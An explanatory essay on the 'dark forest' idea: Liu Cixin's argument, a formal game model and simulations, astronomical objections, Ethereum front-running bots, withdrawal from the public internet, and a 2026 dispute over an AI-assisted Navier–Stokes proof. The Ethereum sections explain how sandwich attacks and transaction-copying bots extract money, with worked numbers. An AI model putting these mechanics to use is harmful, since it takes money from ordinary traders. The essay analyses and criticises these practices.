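# The "dark forest": Liu Cixin's image of hidden, hostile civilizations and its uses for Ethereum, the internet and AI

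## Liu Cixin's argument for a silent universe, and when it holds

The dark forest is a proposed explanation of why humans have found no sign of alien civilizations. It comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. In the novel, the universe is full of civilizations that keep silent because others may destroy any civilization they notice. Programmers have since applied the image to bots that exploit pending transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, essayists to people leaving the public internet, and researchers to AI systems or states that might attack one another first.

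Liu's argument is a response to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. In *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, the science journalist Robin George Andrews reasons that humanity is young and the universe is ancient, so another civilization should have turned up by now. The many proposed solutions include that life is very rare and that civilizations die young. Liu's solution is that other civilizations exist and have good reason to hide.

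### From two axioms to a first strike

Early in the novel, an astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, gives a younger academic, Luo Ji, two axioms for a subject she calls cosmic sociology. The first is that survival is the primary need of a civilization. The second is that civilizations keep growing, while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She adds two phrases, "chain of suspicion" and "technological explosion", and leaves him to work out the rest.

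Suppose one civilization discovers another. It can't learn whether its neighbour is peaceful by asking, because a hostile neighbour would also claim to be peaceful. If the neighbour is 100 light-years away, a reply would also take 200 years to arrive. Even a neighbour that means well may attack out of fear, because it can't be sure that the first civilization is peaceful either. In this chain of suspicion, neither side can be sure of the other's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own intentions.

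Leaving a weak civilization alone is risky for a strong one, because a technological explosion, a sudden leap in ability, can make the weak one dangerous before anyone can react. Humans went from steam engines to spacecraft in a couple of centuries, which is about one exchange of messages in the example above, so waiting gives the neighbour time to catch up. The growth axiom makes it likely that the two will eventually want the same matter, and the survival axiom means that nothing the neighbour could offer in trade outweighs the risk. The dark forest argument concludes that the safe course is to destroy any civilization you find in a first strike and, since everyone else can reason the same way, to stay hidden yourself.

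Luo Ji tests the idea by broadcasting the position of a distant star, which an unknown party later destroys. He then holds off an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of the invaders' home world. David Brin had described a similar scenario of "deadly probes" in a 1983 survey of the Fermi paradox. Greg Bear's 1987 novel *The Forge of God* compares humanity to an infant whose crying in the woods draws the wolves.

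Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, admires the novels but thinks the idea "doesn't make a lot of sense". Assessing the argument in more detail requires working out which steps follow from which assumptions.

### What the axioms leave out

Changkun Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilds the argument as a game between two civilizations and checks the theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. (Lean can't verify that the assumptions describe the universe, as Ou points out.)

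Liu's two axioms are not enough to produce a dark forest. Two civilizations that put survival first and share finite resources have no reason to strike each other if each can reliably verify that the other is friendly. The same is true if a third party punishes aggressors reliably enough, or if defence is so good that strikes never succeed. If the two can talk and respond quickly, the threat of later retaliation can also keep the peace, as it does in many repeated games.

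Ou therefore adds five conditions:

- No authority stands above the civilizations to enforce agreements.
- No civilization can verify another's intentions, because friendly and hostile ones can send identical messages.
- Messages travel no faster than light, so checking takes a very long time and future retaliation loses much of its force.
- A civilization's abilities can jump by an unpredictable amount within the time a message takes.
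- Striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival for at least some combinations of cost and success rate.

Suspicion and the technological explosion are both on this list, so Liu's novel already contained most of it. More surprisingly, the growth axiom never enters the mathematics. Ou treats competition for matter as background that probably makes hostility more common, but the model's result depends on fear and doesn't require scarcity.

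Ou uses a single number, $\pi$, for the chance that another civilization will strike whatever you do. It covers both civilizations that are hostile now and those that become able to destroy you while you wait. Including the second group assumes that a civilization which gains the power to destroy another also gains the will to do it. This assumption is a weak point, and Ou acknowledges that it is an interpretation of Liu that the conditions don't imply. A reader who rejects it should use a smaller $\pi$.

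### The threshold for striking

Suppose two civilizations have found each other, and each must either strike or wait. Let $r$ be the chance that the other side strikes, $q$ the chance that a strike succeeds, $K$ the loss a civilization incurs by striking, and $M$ the loss from extinction.

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is $rqM$. A civilization that strikes is safe if the strike succeeds. If it fails, which happens with chance $1-q$, the target now knows where the attacker is and strikes back, succeeding with chance $q$. The expected loss from striking is therefore $(1-q)qM + K$. Striking is better when $rqM$ is larger than that, and dividing both sides by $qM$ gives

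$$r > 1 - q + \frac{K}{qM}$$

As $M$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but $1-q$ does not change. So even a civilization that cares only about survival should not shoot at the slightest suspicion, because a failed strike can also get it killed.

Take $\pi = 0.1$, meaning that one civilization in ten strikes regardless, and let $M$ be so large that the cost of striking hardly matters. The chance of dying then looks like this:

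| Choice | Strikes usually succeed ($q = 0.7$) | Strikes usually fail ($q = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | 21% | 21% |
| Wait, and only the hostile tenth strikes ($r = 0.1$) | 7% | 3% |
| Wait, and the non-hostile are as likely to strike as not ($r = 0.55$) | 38.5% | 16.5% |
| Wait, and everyone strikes ($r = 1$) | 70% | 30% |

Both columns have two stable outcomes, one where all the non-hostile civilizations wait and one where they all strike, because each one's best reply is to do what the others do. Mutual restraint is better for everyone. The columns differ in which action is safer for a civilization that doesn't know what the other will do. Game theorists call an outcome risk-dominant if its action is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to wait or strike. At $q = 0.7$ striking is risk-dominant, since 21% beats 38.5%. At $q = 0.3$ restraint is. The boundary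 lies at $q = (1-\pi)/2$, or 0.45 in this example. Mutual restraint stops being stable only when $q$ rises above 0.9.

Risk dominance predicts how the two sides behave when neither knows $q$ exactly. Ou proves that if each side observes $q$ with slight noise, then under standard assumptions about that noise, each strikes when its estimate of $q$ is above the boundary and waits when it is below.

The formula does favour striking in one respect, because the chance $r$ appears only in the loss from waiting. This assumes that a striker always fires before the other side does. Across light-years, two strikes could easily cross in flight, leaving each side exposed to the other's. The case for striking first would then be weaker than the table suggests.

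Liu needs the chain of suspicion to drive fear upwards, but it drives fear to certainty only if the initial threat already exceeds the threshold for striking, or if civilizations differ so much that some will strike at almost no fear. At $q = 0.7$ a civilization needs more than 30% fear before it strikes, so a 10% threat leads nobody to strike, and the chain stops at its first link. Ou once argued that a 10% threat was enough, but withdrew the argument in a revision of September 2026. It added to the initial 10% the chance that a harmless neighbour strikes out of fear, and set that chance equal to a civilization's own current level of fear, so the estimate climbed from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271 and eventually to certainty. The mistake was to assume that 10% fear produces a 10% chance of striking.

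Hiding can make sense even if only the hostile civilizations strike. A civilization that others find then still has at least a $\pi q$ chance of being destroyed, which is 7% with the numbers above. Suppose a civilization that nobody has found is safe, and that broadcasting raises its chance of detection by one percentage point. Broadcasting then adds 0.07 percentage points to its risk of extinction. Even this small increase makes broadcasting a bad bet if the civilization gives extinction more than about 1,430 times the weight of the benefits of contact and the burden of hiding combined, as a civilization that puts survival first would.

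Ou's main result is that weak assumptions are enough to explain silence but not striking first. Civilizations stay silent if some of them are hostile, hiding makes detection less likely, and extinction is very bad. For them to strike first, strikes must also usually succeed. Where strikes usually fail, Ou writes, the forest is still dark "but it is no longer a hunting ground", meaning that civilizations still hide but don't strike first.

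### Two simulated forests

The theorems concern two civilizations that have found each other. Ou also simulated larger populations in two quite different ways, with twelve runs of 3,000 steps for each setting.

In the selection model, one hundred civilizations occupy random positions. Each inherits two traits, whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes whatever it detects. A tenth are hostile and always strike. Signals and strikes travel at the speed of light, and strikes succeed 70% of the time. A failed strike provokes a counterstrike, and any strike may expose the attacker to all the others. When a civilization dies, a copy of a survivor replaces it, with occasional mutations. The more peaceful contacts a survivor has had, the more copies it leaves.

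Broadcasting fell from 70% of civilizations to at most 5% in every run, as the theory predicts. But the share with the trait for striking fell to at most 2%, even though a success rate of 0.7 is well above the 0.45 boundary. Detection was rarely mutual, so a civilization that shot at whatever it found mostly killed neighbours that didn't know it existed. The resulting retaliation and exposure did it more harm than it avoided by occasionally removing a real threat. Striking survived only when 30% of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95% of the time, and there was no chance of witnesses. Most civilizations kept broadcasting when none were hostile and there was enough to gain from contact.

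In the reasoning model, civilizations arise at random times and places, start small, and grow. Occasionally one jumps fivefold in capability. A strike is more likely to succeed the stronger the attacker is relative to its target. Each civilization chooses its strategy by watching what happens to others and applying Ou's formulas, rather than inheriting one. Newcomers start out assuming that almost nobody strikes, so they broadcast. This usually turns out badly for them. A median of 13% survived for 100 steps, and only about 10% of those survivors were still broadcasting.

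Here striking did benefit the attacker, but only against weaker civilizations. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times smaller, 60% of those between two and five times smaller, 1% of their peers, and none that were larger. Removing the hostile civilizations made almost no difference. When strikes used a hundred times as many resources, the overall share of discoveries that ended in a first strike fell from 36% to 1%. Without technological explosions, it was 18%. With growth switched off and all civilizations equal, none struck first, 87% of newcomers survived, and the universe was silent and peaceful.

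This second forest is much closer to Liu's, in which old civilizations wipe out young ones. It also shows that his argument depends on a large gap in strength and on strikes that the strong can make with almost no loss. Ou chose the settings, and both models leave out alliances and movement, so I would use the percentages to see which assumptions matter most, not to estimate anything about the real universe.

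### Objections from astronomy

The argument for silence needs only modest assumptions, but one of them, that hiding works, is open to dispute. Harvey Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that anything able to act takes up space and is never perfectly cold, so others can in principle detect it. Astronomers already look for unintended signs of civilizations, such as heat from huge structures built around stars to collect their energy, and have found a few candidates but confirmed none. If a large civilization is visible whatever it does, it gains little by keeping its radios off. This weakens Liu's answer to the Fermi paradox more than his advice to stay silent. Even a small reduction in the chance of detection may be worthwhile when extinction is at stake, but it would not explain why we have detected no other civilizations.

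A second objection considers aliens that don't try to hide. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" aliens, which expand fast and visibly change the space they hold. Humans seem to have appeared early, since if advanced life has to pass several very unlikely steps, most of it should arise much later than today. Grabby aliens would explain our early appearance by filling the universe and leaving no room for latecomers. The regions they hold should typically look larger than the full moon in our sky. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that these aliens spread at more than half the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after becoming visible.

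Hiding offers little protection in such a universe, because an expansionist civilization that takes every star in its path would not wait for a signal before attacking. Hanson and colleagues do not draw that conclusion themselves. They do calculate that quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. Liu's argument requires many civilizations, but on these figures there would be very few.

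Much of this assumes that expansion would be visible, and Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed. Magnus Vinding argues that expansionists might spread quietly, leaving young civilizations alone until they threaten to become rivals. They might do this to study newcomers or, as in the dark forest, because they fear unknown enemies, among other reasons. One objection is that a single defiant faction would break the silence, but Vinding answers that a much larger quiet majority could suppress it. He offers this as a neglected possibility, not the most likely one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) likewise treats the missing signs of giant civilizations as evidence against loud expansion only. But quiet expansion would support only part of Liu's picture, because a young civilization cannot hide by avoiding radio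 transmissions if the expansionists are already nearby and watching.

Other critics accept that civilizations might meet but question whether they would fight. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, had warned that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties attack each other out of mutual distrust. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that the presence of many other civilizations could prevent this. Finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen. Since none has attacked us, perhaps something restrains them, and if both sides expect restraint, neither needs to strike. Jebari and Asker don't identify what restrains them, which leaves a large gap in the argument. One candidate is the risk of being seen by others, since having more neighbours is a reason to hide but also makes striking riskier. In Ou's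 model, each additional civilization that might see a strike makes striking less attractive. Dam proves that an argument for striking first that assumes nothing about unseen parties can fail if there is a 50% chance that one of them will act, unless every alternative means certain destruction.

Applying the dark forest to another setting requires saying who hides, how others detect them, what the strike is, and what the striker gains. In Liu's version, every civilization hides, and a broadcast or some other trace reveals it. The strike destroys the target from so far away that the victim may never learn who sent it. The striker takes nothing from the victim and gains only the removal of a civilization that might one day have destroyed it.

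## Ethereum's pending transactions and the bots that copy them

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers keep in sync. It records payments and holds smart contracts, which are programs that store money and release it according to their code. People use them to trade currencies, lend, and borrow without a bank.

To do anything on Ethereum, a user signs a transaction that includes a fee and sends it to one of these computers, which passes it on to others. The transaction then waits in the mempool, the public pool of unconfirmed transactions, where anyone can read what it would do.

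Transactions leave the mempool in ordered batches called blocks. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum's software randomly picks a participant, called a validator, to propose the next block. Validators replaced miners in 2022. Most validators let specialists called block builders choose and order the transactions, and accept whichever block pays them the most.

Ethereum transactions are not necessarily executed in the order they were sent. Computers around the world receive the same transactions in different orders. Grieve and Seira (2025) argue in *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets*, a submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the investment firm Paradigm, that Ethereum could enforce order of arrival only by putting one computer in charge. Builders instead choose the order that earns them the most, so someone who sees your transaction can front-run it, which means offering a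 higher fee to get their own executed before yours.

Many front-running bots look for particular kinds of transaction, such as large trades. A generalized front-runner works without identifying what a transaction is for. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a page on Ethereum's official website, explains that the bot copies a pending transaction, replaces the sender's address with its operator's, and runs the altered version privately to check whether the operator would make a profit. If so, the bot submits the copy with a higher fee, and the copy takes the money before the original executes.

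### Two rescues

Dan Robinson encountered such a bot in August 2020 while trying to save a stranger's money. Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), both then at Paradigm, tell the story in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, published on 28 August.

Uniswap is an exchange made up of smart contracts. Its traders swap currencies with shared pools, and people who contribute to a pool receive tokens that entitle them to a share of it. Someone had accidentally sent about $12,000 worth of these tokens to the pool's own contract. The contract has a function called "burn", which destroys any such tokens the contract holds and pays out the matching currency to an address the caller chooses. Since the tokens were already there, anyone who called the function could take the money.

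Nobody had done so in about eight hours. Robinson could call "burn" himself and return the proceeds, but the call would first appear in the mempool, where a bot could copy it and substitute its own address. Waiting was also risky, because the next person to withdraw their own share of the pool would accidentally receive the stranded money.

Robinson, Konstantopoulos and the engineer Alberto Cuesta Cañada therefore disguised the call using two contracts. The Getter would call "burn" only if the Setter had switched it on, and would otherwise fail. A bot that tested the Getter transaction alone would see it fail and find nothing to steal. To discover the money, it would have to run the Setter transaction first and then the Getter. The rescuers hoped that both transactions would be included in the same block before any bot did this.

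Infura, the service the rescuers used to reach the network, kept rejecting the Getter transaction because it looked as if it would fail, as the disguise intended. After several attempts, the rescuers grew careless under time pressure and let the second transaction land in a later block than the first. The Getter was now switched on, so a bot that tested the second transaction alone could see the payout. The bot couldn't use the Getter, which accepted calls only from its owner, but it could copy the Getter's call to "burn". Someone took the money seconds after the transaction entered the mempool. The rescuers' transaction was processed but returned an error because there was nothing left to withdraw.

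The money had been in public view all along, but the attempt to move it alerted the bots to it. In Liu's novel, Luo Ji similarly dooms a star by broadcasting its position.

A much larger rescue succeeded on 15 September 2020 by avoiding the mempool. In *Escaping the Dark Forest*, the security researcher samczsun describes finding a flaw in a Lien Finance contract that held more than 25,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth $9.6 million. Anyone could create the project's tokens for free and exchange them for the ether. A public warning would have alerted thieves, and bots might have copied a rescue transaction sent through the mempool.

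The rescuers asked SparkPool, a mining pool, to put their transactions in a block without broadcasting them. SparkPool built the feature in two hours, then spent more time fixing bugs. The rescuers sent it four transactions, and about 15 blocks later it produced a block that included them. The transactions moved newly created tokens to Lien's team, which exchanged them for the ether.

This plan meant showing SparkPool how to take $9.6 million. The rescuers considered that risky enough to ask for Lien's permission first.

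### What the bots earn, and from whom

The stranded $12,000 is an example of maximal (originally "miner") extractable value, or MEV, the profit available from choosing, ordering or inserting transactions in a block. Money that anyone can take is unusual. Users more often lose money to sandwich attacks, in which a bot buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 of some token, and sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Ignoring fees, a trader who spends 10 ether receives about 9,901 tokens. If a bot spends 10 ether first, the price rises and the trader gets only about 9,707 tokens, 2% fewer. The bot then sells its 9,901 tokens for about 10.2 ether, making a profit of about 0.2 ether. Traders can limit this loss by setting the worst price they will accept, since the trade fails if the price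 is any worse.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.79 million sandwiches of transactions in Ethereum's public mempool between July 2023 and June 2026, with a median profit of around $10. Totals are less certain. In March 2026, a public dashboard showed sandwich bots making $4.7 million in 30 days, but *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of the MEV research group Flashbots, traced 99% of that to three attacks involving obscure tokens that the dashboard had mispriced. The dashboard had recorded a $1.79 million loss on a trade of $1.44. Correcting those errors lowers the average loss per sandwiched trade from about $98 to $22, which implies total losses of roughly $1.4 million for the month. Flashbots has an interest in Ethereum looking safe, but anyone can check those trades on the public record.

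Some MEV is useful. If a token is cheaper on one exchange than on another, a bot that buys on the first and sells on the second brings the prices together. Bots also compete to close out loans whose collateral has lost too much value, which protects the lenders. Even copying someone's transaction can do good. *Your Exploit is Mine* (2023) presents a system that front-runs thieves to rescue users' funds.

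Grieve and Seira defend MEV partly on these grounds. They also argue that even a sandwich isn't market manipulation, because the bot makes real trades using public information and Ethereum has never guaranteed that transactions will execute in order of arrival. The Bank for International Settlements and three other international bodies have compared MEV to manipulation, and DSHR's Blog (2022) notes that front-running is illegal in conventional finance. Paradigm also has money at stake, since it has invested in both Uniswap and Flashbots.

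The case for arbitrage and loan liquidation is good, but it hardly justifies sandwiches, which profit by making the trader's price worse. Paradigm's earlier essay *MEV and me* took a harsher view of sandwiches, calling them "malignant" and an "invisible tax" on users.

### Whom a hidden transaction must trust

Private channels like the one SparkPool improvised have become a normal way to trade. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of Ethereum swaps visible in the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026. According to the Flashbots forum post, private channels carried 85% of trades on decentralized exchanges in March 2026, and 95% of their volume. Private channels carry a smaller share of Ethereum transactions overall. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) found that this share rose from 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025, though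 outages in the mempool records they used made some public transactions look private.

A private transaction still has to reach someone who can put it in a block. If it goes directly to builders, the user must trust them, because they can read it. Many services also run auctions in which they show details of the transaction to searchers, the people who operate trading bots. The searchers bid for the right to trade immediately after it, and the user gets part of the proceeds. The user has to trust the operator to reject harmful bids, and the searchers not to use what they learn to attack the transaction in another way.

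This trust is sometimes misplaced. Over the same three years, Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwiches around Ethereum transactions that had never entered the public mempool. Seven bots, apparently all run by one operator, carried them out. The attacks did not cluster in any particular builder's blocks, but two-thirds of the victims of successful attacks appeared in the records of at least one auction. Sending a transaction to two auctions can be riskier than sending it to one. One service reveals only selected details and another mixes real transactions with decoys, but a bot can pick out the real ones by comparing the two feeds.

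Private transactions can also become public by accident. Validators occasionally discard a block after its proposer has broadcast it and revealed the transactions inside. Bots sandwiched 2,875 private transactions that had probably leaked this way.

Even so, private submission seems to protect most Ethereum users fairly well. The seven bots made only about $255,000 after fees in three years. But the lack of a public mempool doesn't guarantee safety. Solana, another blockchain, passes transactions directly to the next few validators, yet bots there carried out 28 million sandwiches in the same period and kept about $345 million. On a third network, Base, one bot targeted accounts that made a similar trade about every two minutes, so regularly that the bot could attack the next trade without seeing it first.

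An encrypted mempool would hide transactions from builders too. As Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach describe in *On the limits of encrypted mempools*, users broadcast encrypted transactions, and the network fixes their order before anyone can read them. In the threshold designs that Passerat-Palmbach (2026) surveys in *SoK*, a committee shares the power to decrypt, so no member can read a transaction alone. Users must trust that not enough members will collude to read transactions early. *Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026) adds that security depends on what members gain from decrypting honestly and on how concentrated the validators are.

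Some attacks don't require collusion. The security firm zkSecurity describes how a malicious proposer could fill a block with computation-heavy transactions and place the target transaction near the end. The network would decrypt the target but have no room to execute it, leaving its contents exposed. A wallet or trading app could also leak a transaction before encrypting it.

Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* that Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, will write the division of work between builders and validators into Ethereum's rules. Builders will still be able to read the unencrypted transactions they receive. Developers plan to activate the upgrade on a test network on 15 December 2026 but have set no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

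### Predators without fear

Robinson and Konstantopoulos describe a dark forest as "an environment in which detection means certain death". On Ethereum, detection can mean losing a profit, as it did in their rescue attempt. But the victim of a sandwich attack usually gets a slightly worse price and can trade again the next day.

On Ethereum, the party that hides is a user whose transaction a bot could copy or exploit. Unlike Liu's civilizations, which can stay silent indefinitely, the user must reveal the transaction to someone for it to execute. The user can only choose whom to tell, so every defence involves trusting somebody.

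Ethereum also lacks the chain of suspicion in Liu's novel, because a bot can read a pending transaction and calculate, with little guesswork, what a copy or a sandwich would earn. The sender's intentions make no difference to that calculation, so the bot took the money even though Robinson was trying to return it to its owner.

A bot strikes by copying a pending transaction or sandwiching it, and gains money by doing so. Liu's argument can't explain this, because the sender is no threat to the bot. The chance $r$ that the other side attacks is therefore zero, and Ou's condition for striking is never met, however likely the strike is to succeed. Bots strike because the victim has something they can take, a motive that Ou's formula leaves out, and they would do so even if every user were known to be harmless.

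Attacking automatically is also risky for the bots. In May 2026, a well-known sandwich bot called jaredfromsubway committed more than $1.14 million to front-run a trade worth a few dollars. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that an attacker exploited the bot's automatic behaviour in June. Over several weeks, the attacker set up 66 counterfeit tokens with fake trading pools and let the bot make small real profits in test trades. In larger trades, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its real tokens, and that permission remained in place afterwards. The attacker then took about $7.5 million in a single transaction.

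## Withdrawing from the public internet and hiding ideas from AI companies

In his May 2019 essay *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, applied Liu's image to everyday life online. He argued that advertising, tracking and trolling were driving people off the big public platforms and into newsletters, group chats and invite-only message boards. Search engines don't index these places, and members know who else is there, so people can be themselves without risking their reputations. Confusingly, Strickler used "dark forest" for both the dangerous public internet and the refuges from it.

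He was uneasy about the retreat because the big platforms would keep their power over public opinion. People who left would lose influence to those who stayed, though they would still have to live in the same world.

The writer Venkatesh Rao called the private spaces the "cozyweb", where people paste text and screenshots into chats instead of linking to public pages. Maggie Appleton, a designer, sketched the two ideas together, with the dark forest above ground and the cozyweb in burrows underneath. Her 2023 essay, *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI*, added a new reason to leave the public web, which is that AI can fill it with so much text that readers stop believing there are real people behind it. She advises those who stay to write unmistakably original things, drawing on conversations and experiences that a model doesn't have.

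It is hard to say how many people have moved their posting from public to private spaces. Private messages are difficult to count, and there seems to be no good 2025 or 2026 measurement of the shift.

Bogna Konior's 2020 pamphlet *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* shares Strickler's title but presents a separate theory. Konior, who teaches at NYU Shanghai, developed it into a book in 2025. Strickler blames particular predators, whereas Konior thinks being visible at all is dangerous, which means that even a group chat offers limited protection. NYU Shanghai's summary of the book, which has the same title, compares internet users to "camouflaged life-forms" whose survival depends on "strategic silence". The book extends this idea to machines that learn to conceal things.

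### The case against retreating

Erin Kissane, who writes about online networks, objects to Strickler's and Appleton's picture in *Against the Dark Forest*, a December 2024 essay on her site wrecka.ge. She grants that it captures a real problem that scholars call context collapse, where a post written for one group reaches another that reads it very differently, sometimes ruining lives. But she thinks the picture is a bad guide for anyone in a position to fix the problem.

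The dark forest picture of the internet is mostly about threats to the reputation, mood and productivity of fairly comfortable people, but the worst harm fell on others. According to the United Nations, Facebook contributed to ethnic cleansing and genocide in Myanmar. More than 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the US and Canada, while the company gave them only 13% of its moderation resources. Amnesty International found that Black women were 84% more likely than white women to receive abusive or otherwise problematic messages on Twitter. Moving to a newsletter does little to help most of these people.

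Kissane also thinks the image hides who is responsible. Executives chose designs that help a few bad actors assemble mobs, and kept them when the harm became obvious. Retreat would be the only reasonable course, she writes, if people behaved this badly whatever the software. But governments can force the companies to change, and other people can build something better. One of Ou's conditions for a dark forest is missing, because governments have authority over the platforms, even if they rarely use it.

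Retreat is also easiest for people who already have readers, customers and friends, and so need the public internet least. Newcomers still have to find them, and strangers have to find each other before they can organize a response to a disaster. Kissane wants many partly connected places with their own rules, some sheltered and some open. She doubts that anyone can govern a single global platform well, and warns that a decentralized copy of Twitter might be bad in a different way.

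Strickler had already conceded part of this, since his worry about lost influence is close to hers. He could also reply that someone facing a mob this week can't wait for better platforms, and that joining a group chat doesn't stop anybody from building them. I think that's a good defence of individual retreat, but it doesn't help the newcomers, who are easy to forget when the image presents hiding as the only way to survive.

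### Things that avoid being noticed

*Dark Forest Theories*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the image more loosely, with almost no role for predators. It is about people who see that something is missing and ask why nobody is doing it, when often somebody is doing it out of sight. For example, a newcomer to the author's community announced that nobody was building good group houses. There were several, all closed to outsiders so that residents could learn to trust each other.

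Good meetups can be hard to find for a similar reason. The best ones may be private, and the public ones attract people who weren't invited to the private ones, which drives away those who might have improved them. Likewise, people do try to persuade AI companies to change, but they do it quietly, because a company is likely to ignore anyone who calls it terrible.

The post calls the threat of cosmic extermination "pretty overkill" for some of these cases. A reviewer who helps with meetups found the idea useful because they had sometimes looked into an apparent gap and found that meetups did exist there. The reviewer also wanted to know how to tell a hidden thing from one that doesn't exist. Asking around can help with meetups, but astronomers have the same difficulty with the Fermi paradox, since silence fits both an empty universe and one where civilizations are hiding.

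### When originality is the risk

Appleton's advice to be original looks less safe if the danger is that someone will copy your idea. Programmers used to share ideas and source code freely because ideas were easy to come by and hard to build, so a rival who read about your project still had months of work to do. In 2026 some of them began to argue that AI had removed this protection, because a large company that notices a small one's product can now spend money on computing power and produce its own version within days.

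Asking an AI for help might give the idea away even earlier, because the company running the model can learn from prompts what people want to build. It can do this by tracking which questions are becoming common, without anyone reading the individual prompts. Anything new that people publish can also become training data, so even attempts to out-invent the AI companies can improve their models. Unlike Liu's hunters, these companies have no reason to destroy the inventors, because they profit from the inventors' later ideas.

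Other programmers have raised some good objections:

- If AI lets you do ten hours' work in one, you can spend the ten hours on something more ambitious, and a copyist with the same tools will also need about ten.
- Software is only a small part of most businesses. Spotify has survived although much larger companies offer the same service. (A small developer tool with few loyal customers would be easier to displace.)
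- Search engines have known what people want for decades, and large companies could always assign a team to imitate a product.
- Few ideas have only one source, so someone who keeps quiet may simply watch another person publish first and take the credit.

The last objection is strongest for ordinary products, which many people could think of. It is weaker for a specialized research problem that only a few people are working on in a particular way, especially if they send months of drafts to one AI company's servers. A dispute over such a problem began in September 2026.

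### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Solving A or B requires a proof that blow-up never happens, while solving C or D requires an example where it does, in which a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

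Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups in related equations using an outside force that was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach as a personal project, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In a statement of 7 September, Buckmaster says that on 15 August they obtained a blowup with smooth forcing for the Euler equations, which ignore viscosity. They verified the proof in Lean a week later and wanted to spend several more weeks making it readable.

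OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on 1 September the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 AI agents had found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, and on 5 September a group of about 10,000 proved version C. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars".

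Meanwhile, on 3 September, Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI to correct the rumours. The mathematician replied that any details would be useful "to avoid competing". This closely resembles Liu's chain of suspicion, because telling OpenAI what he had might have prevented a race or helped the company win it. Buckmaster put off the conversation until 6 September, by which time OpenAI had its proof. He and Alpöge released their Euler result the next day in a write-up he called "AI slop", and OpenAI announced its result the day after.

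Neither side disputes that a rumour about the pair prompted OpenAI's effort, or that the effort used an enormous amount of computing. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told them the proof had needed "very little human input". He says he then learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on it. OpenAI's published account describes staff redirecting agents and passing useful findings from one group to another.

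It is unclear whether the pair's own work helped OpenAI. They had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and, he says, got no answer. He was also suspicious because OpenAI had used a smooth outside force, a route almost nobody else he knew of was trying. But he wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

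OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. In its first statement, the company said it thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. A day later, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project, which had lasted about a year.

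The methods may be similar for an innocent reason. The official problem includes the versions with an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all four versions to separate groups of agents, which could search a stored copy of the internet. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says the proof follows a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whom OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could have found that strategy in published work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. The drafts could still have had some influence, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that they did.

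Buckmaster and OpenAI also argued about credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed, among other options, that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result, and that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster declined. Bubeck says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says it had offered a joint announcement recognizing Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority, and it has since acknowledged their priority on the forced Euler problem.

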